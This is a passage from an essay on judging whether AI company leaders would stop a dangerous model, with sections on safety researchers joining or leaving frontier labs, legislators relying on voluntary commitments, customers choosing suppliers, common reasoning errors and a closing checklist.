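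One event can still provide evidence for two of the questions if each part of the evidence is new. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, which is evidence about what its leaders would choose. They still hold to that refusal months later, after losing in court, which is evidence about whether their decisions last.

### Should a safety researcher join or stay?

In an open letter on October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He begins with his own mistakes. He says he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing the work he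 loved. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems that nobody knew how to control.

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks no country or company is ready to safely build the AI that companies are racing to build. He therefore rejects their arguments that America must build it before China and that each of them would use it more morally than its rivals. He also doubts that governments will regulate it in time. He would like researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

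He accepts part of the case for staying, writing that employees have far more information and resources than the public and that he doesn't judge those who stay.

Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, describes the same kind of self-deception in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* and recalls not seeing its full extent until after leaving the company this summer. These accounts are honest and rather painful, but they can't show how common the problem is, because people who examine their reasons and decide to stay seldom publish an essay about it. People who leave can also fool themselves, since someone who gave up a large salary has a motive to believe that it was necessary. Bengio is recruiting, which could bias his account too.

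Joe Carlsmith's post makes a detailed case for joining, while conceding a great deal to the critics. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. He gives three main reasons for joining anyway:

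- A frontier company can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing believable evidence of it.
- His own work could do good even if the company did harm overall.
- Slowing AI down mostly buys time to learn how to make it safe, and somebody has to do that work.

Carlsmith wrote this 11 months before Bengio's letter, so it is not a reply. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race even if no other company did, and he wished he were more confident that it would. Anthropic has since dropped its pause pledge, which gives him less reason for confidence.

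Bengio and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether one person's safety work can do much good inside a company that is racing. Better tests make leaders more likely to recognise a danger, but this is useful only if they then stop. Based on the answers to the three questions, the chance that they stop is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, with the engaged leader under pressure, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, under the enforced rule. The same research would therefore be almost twice as valuable under the rule. A researcher with a job offer should ask for an example of a launch that changed because of a safety team's findings.

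There is evidence that staff can influence their companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, an advice page from a careers charity, reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn, warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this may be getting harder. They write that staff used to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that former colleagues are now afraid to do so. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, so they are defending themselves as well as their colleagues. The company's directors could find out who is right by asking the remaining staff in confidence.

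Some researchers prefer to use their influence quietly. One at a frontier company replied to the post *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025) that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and make it harder to change anything. That may be true for many people, but Evan Hubinger has published a bleak view of Anthropic's readiness and still leads a team there.

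Another argument for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers he knows feel caught between leaving the job to someone less careful and taking part in enormous harm. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that replaceability doesn't excuse harmful work, because a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher who leaves is a real loss.

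So the role probably matters more than the company. 80,000 Hours thinks protecting a powerful model from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but it advises people to avoid sales, communications and work on stronger models unless they trust the leaders a great deal. The group's largest funder has ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky, one of the funder's co-founders. Bengio's appeal is hard to answer for someone whose main job is making models more capable, but staying is easier to defend for someone whose safety findings have changed a decision.

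Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he thinks companies will slow down only when outsiders can see what they are doing. If two offers are otherwise similar, this kind of job now looks better than another safety post at Anthropic. Carlsmith acknowledges that the company may already employ too much of the field's talent, and METR has only six people working inside it.

Anyone who joins should write down in advance what would make them leave, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI. They also need to be able to afford to leave. An Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that their shares hardly affected what they argued for inside the company. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that sways them. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now and reconsider later. A company could avoid much of this possible bias by paying safety staff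 the same amount in cash.

Keeping friends outside the company would help too. This may be getting harder at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

### Should a legislator rely on voluntary commitments?

Legislators can't choose who runs an AI company, so they need an arrangement that works reasonably well whoever is in charge. In the worked example, the rule raises the engaged leader's chance of stopping a danger from 34% to 65%. Suppose that without the rule, the less engaged leader would have only a 30% chance of choosing to stop and a 70% chance of making that decision hold. His overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 13%, compared with 49% under the rule. The engaged leader is therefore nearly three times as likely as he is to stop the danger without the rule, but only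 about a third more likely with it, so it matters much less who gets the job.

Several leaders have practically told legislators not to rely on them. In September, Bengio pointed out in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. Such an admission may well be honest, but if competition prevents a company from stopping alone, as its leader says, then a voluntary promise to stop probably won't hold.

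A legislator should therefore not let voluntary commitments replace law where a failure could kill many people. The commitments are still useful as a first draft of the law, because companies can't easily call a practice impossible when a competitor already follows it. Benton suggests adding minimum standards for safety frameworks, independent assessments, and stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. The minimum standards are especially important because California's law requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company write it.

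Hinton, Bengio and some 400 other scientists called in October for an international regulator and public reporting of companies' AI breaches, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Public reports would let voters and customers react to an incident, unlike California's confidential reports.

A bad law could be worse than none, particularly if it cancels better ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Legislators should compare a company's proposed bill with both the laws it would replace and the company's current promises.

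### Should a customer choose one supplier over another?

A hospital choosing between two suppliers needs to adapt the questions, because it mostly wants to know whether each supplier would notice a fault that affects patients, tell the hospital promptly and keep the service running during repairs. A chief executive's views on extinction have little bearing on any of these.

The hospital can estimate how much a difference in trust might be worth. Suppose one supplier charges $400,000 a year and the other $500,000, and a serious fault that the supplier hid would cost the hospital $2 million. If the hospital puts the yearly chance of this at 10% for the cheaper supplier and 6% for the more expensive one, the expected yearly losses are $200,000 and $120,000. The more expensive supplier saves $80,000 in expected losses but charges $100,000 more, so the cheaper one is the better choice. The hospital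 should pay the higher price only if the chance is more than five percentage points higher with the cheaper supplier.

It could also test both products on its own cases. If testing caught half of the hidden faults in either product, the more expensive one would save only $40,000. So for most customers, the quality of their own testing and contracts will matter more than their opinion of the leaders.

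A policy can be good for safety but bad for customers. Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it doesn't store a customer's conversations, but recently reversed the decision. Zarkesh lists this among the cases where a safety policy gave way to competition. Stored conversations presumably make misuse easier to detect, so someone worried about weapons might count the reversal against Anthropic, but a hospital with confidential records would probably welcome it.

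Leaders who are willing to withdraw a dangerous model may also interrupt a customer's service at short notice. That risk is a good reason to keep a second supplier, but it doesn't justify preferring leaders who would never withdraw a model.

### Common errors

People often call a company safe because its rivals are worse. A verdict that relies on a comparison, such as "at least they publish their tests", is a sign of this mistake. Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Readers can avoid this mistake if, before looking at any company, they decide what chance of stopping a danger would be good enough.

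It is easy to mistake a leader's sincerity for safety, especially if they have worried about AI for years. Zarkesh is confident that Amodei is driven by immense care for the world, and argues that this care can speed up the race. Leaders who believe their company will do more good than its rivals can come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. An outsider is making this mistake if their notes under "choose to stop" only describe the leader's feelings. The notes should include at least one thing the leader gave up.

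Honest leaders also break promises, because they misjudge how long something will take or learn that a safeguard doesn't work. It is therefore a mistake to read every broken promise as bad faith. Someone who reacts the same way to a test that finished three days late and to a company dropping its pledge to pause has probably stopped looking at the evidence. If 30% of honest leaders and 60% of dishonest ones would have broken a particular promise, the breach only doubles the odds of dishonesty. The breach still matters for the third question, because a broken promise doesn't protect anyone, even if the leader made it honestly.

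People can also judge a whole company by one leader they admire. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) remembers being unsure about a job offer from Anthropic in 2022. Then, over a long chat, a charming co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join. The conversation may have been evidence about the co-founder's contacts, but it showed little about how the company would decide whether to release a model.

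Disliking a leader can also distort how you judge their actions. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of Altman, because trusting OpenAI would make Anthropic's own racing harder to justify. OpenAI recently published closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, without any assurance that rivals would do the same. Zarkesh considers this a real act of good faith, but notes that OpenAI may want limits on AI progress to use a measure that favours it. A reader who dismisses the disclosure because of Altman's reputation has not assessed the disclosure itself. One way to catch this error is to ask whether the same act would seem more impressive if a different company had done it.

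### A one-page checklist

1. Write down the decision, the danger that matters most to it, and how confident you need to be. Do this before looking at any company.
2. Estimate what stopping would cost the company in money, customers and lead.
3. Recognise: find out who tests for the danger, how much time they get and whether anyone outside the company can see the results.
4. Choose: look for a time when the leaders gave something up for safety, and for a time when they refused to.
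5. Hold: name the people who could reverse a decision to stop, and those who could force one on an unwilling chief executive.
6. Note where each piece of evidence came from, and count evidence with the same origin once.
7. Read the company's reply to each charge, and check whether the witnesses were free to speak.
8. Multiply the three chances, then try again with each 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower. If that would change your decision, look for more evidence on the lowest of the three.
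9. Imagine that a stranger takes over as chief executive tomorrow. If your verdict would collapse, don't use it for a decision that will last for years.
10. Raise your estimate if the leaders hold back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one, if directors or inspectors change a launch, or if the company accepts a binding rule that it could have avoided.
11. Lower it if the company weakens a safeguard just before having to use it, hides an incident, restricts its inspectors or punishes staff for raising a concern.
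12. Set a date to repeat the exercise, and do it sooner if the company changes its chief executive, its voting rules or its safety framework.
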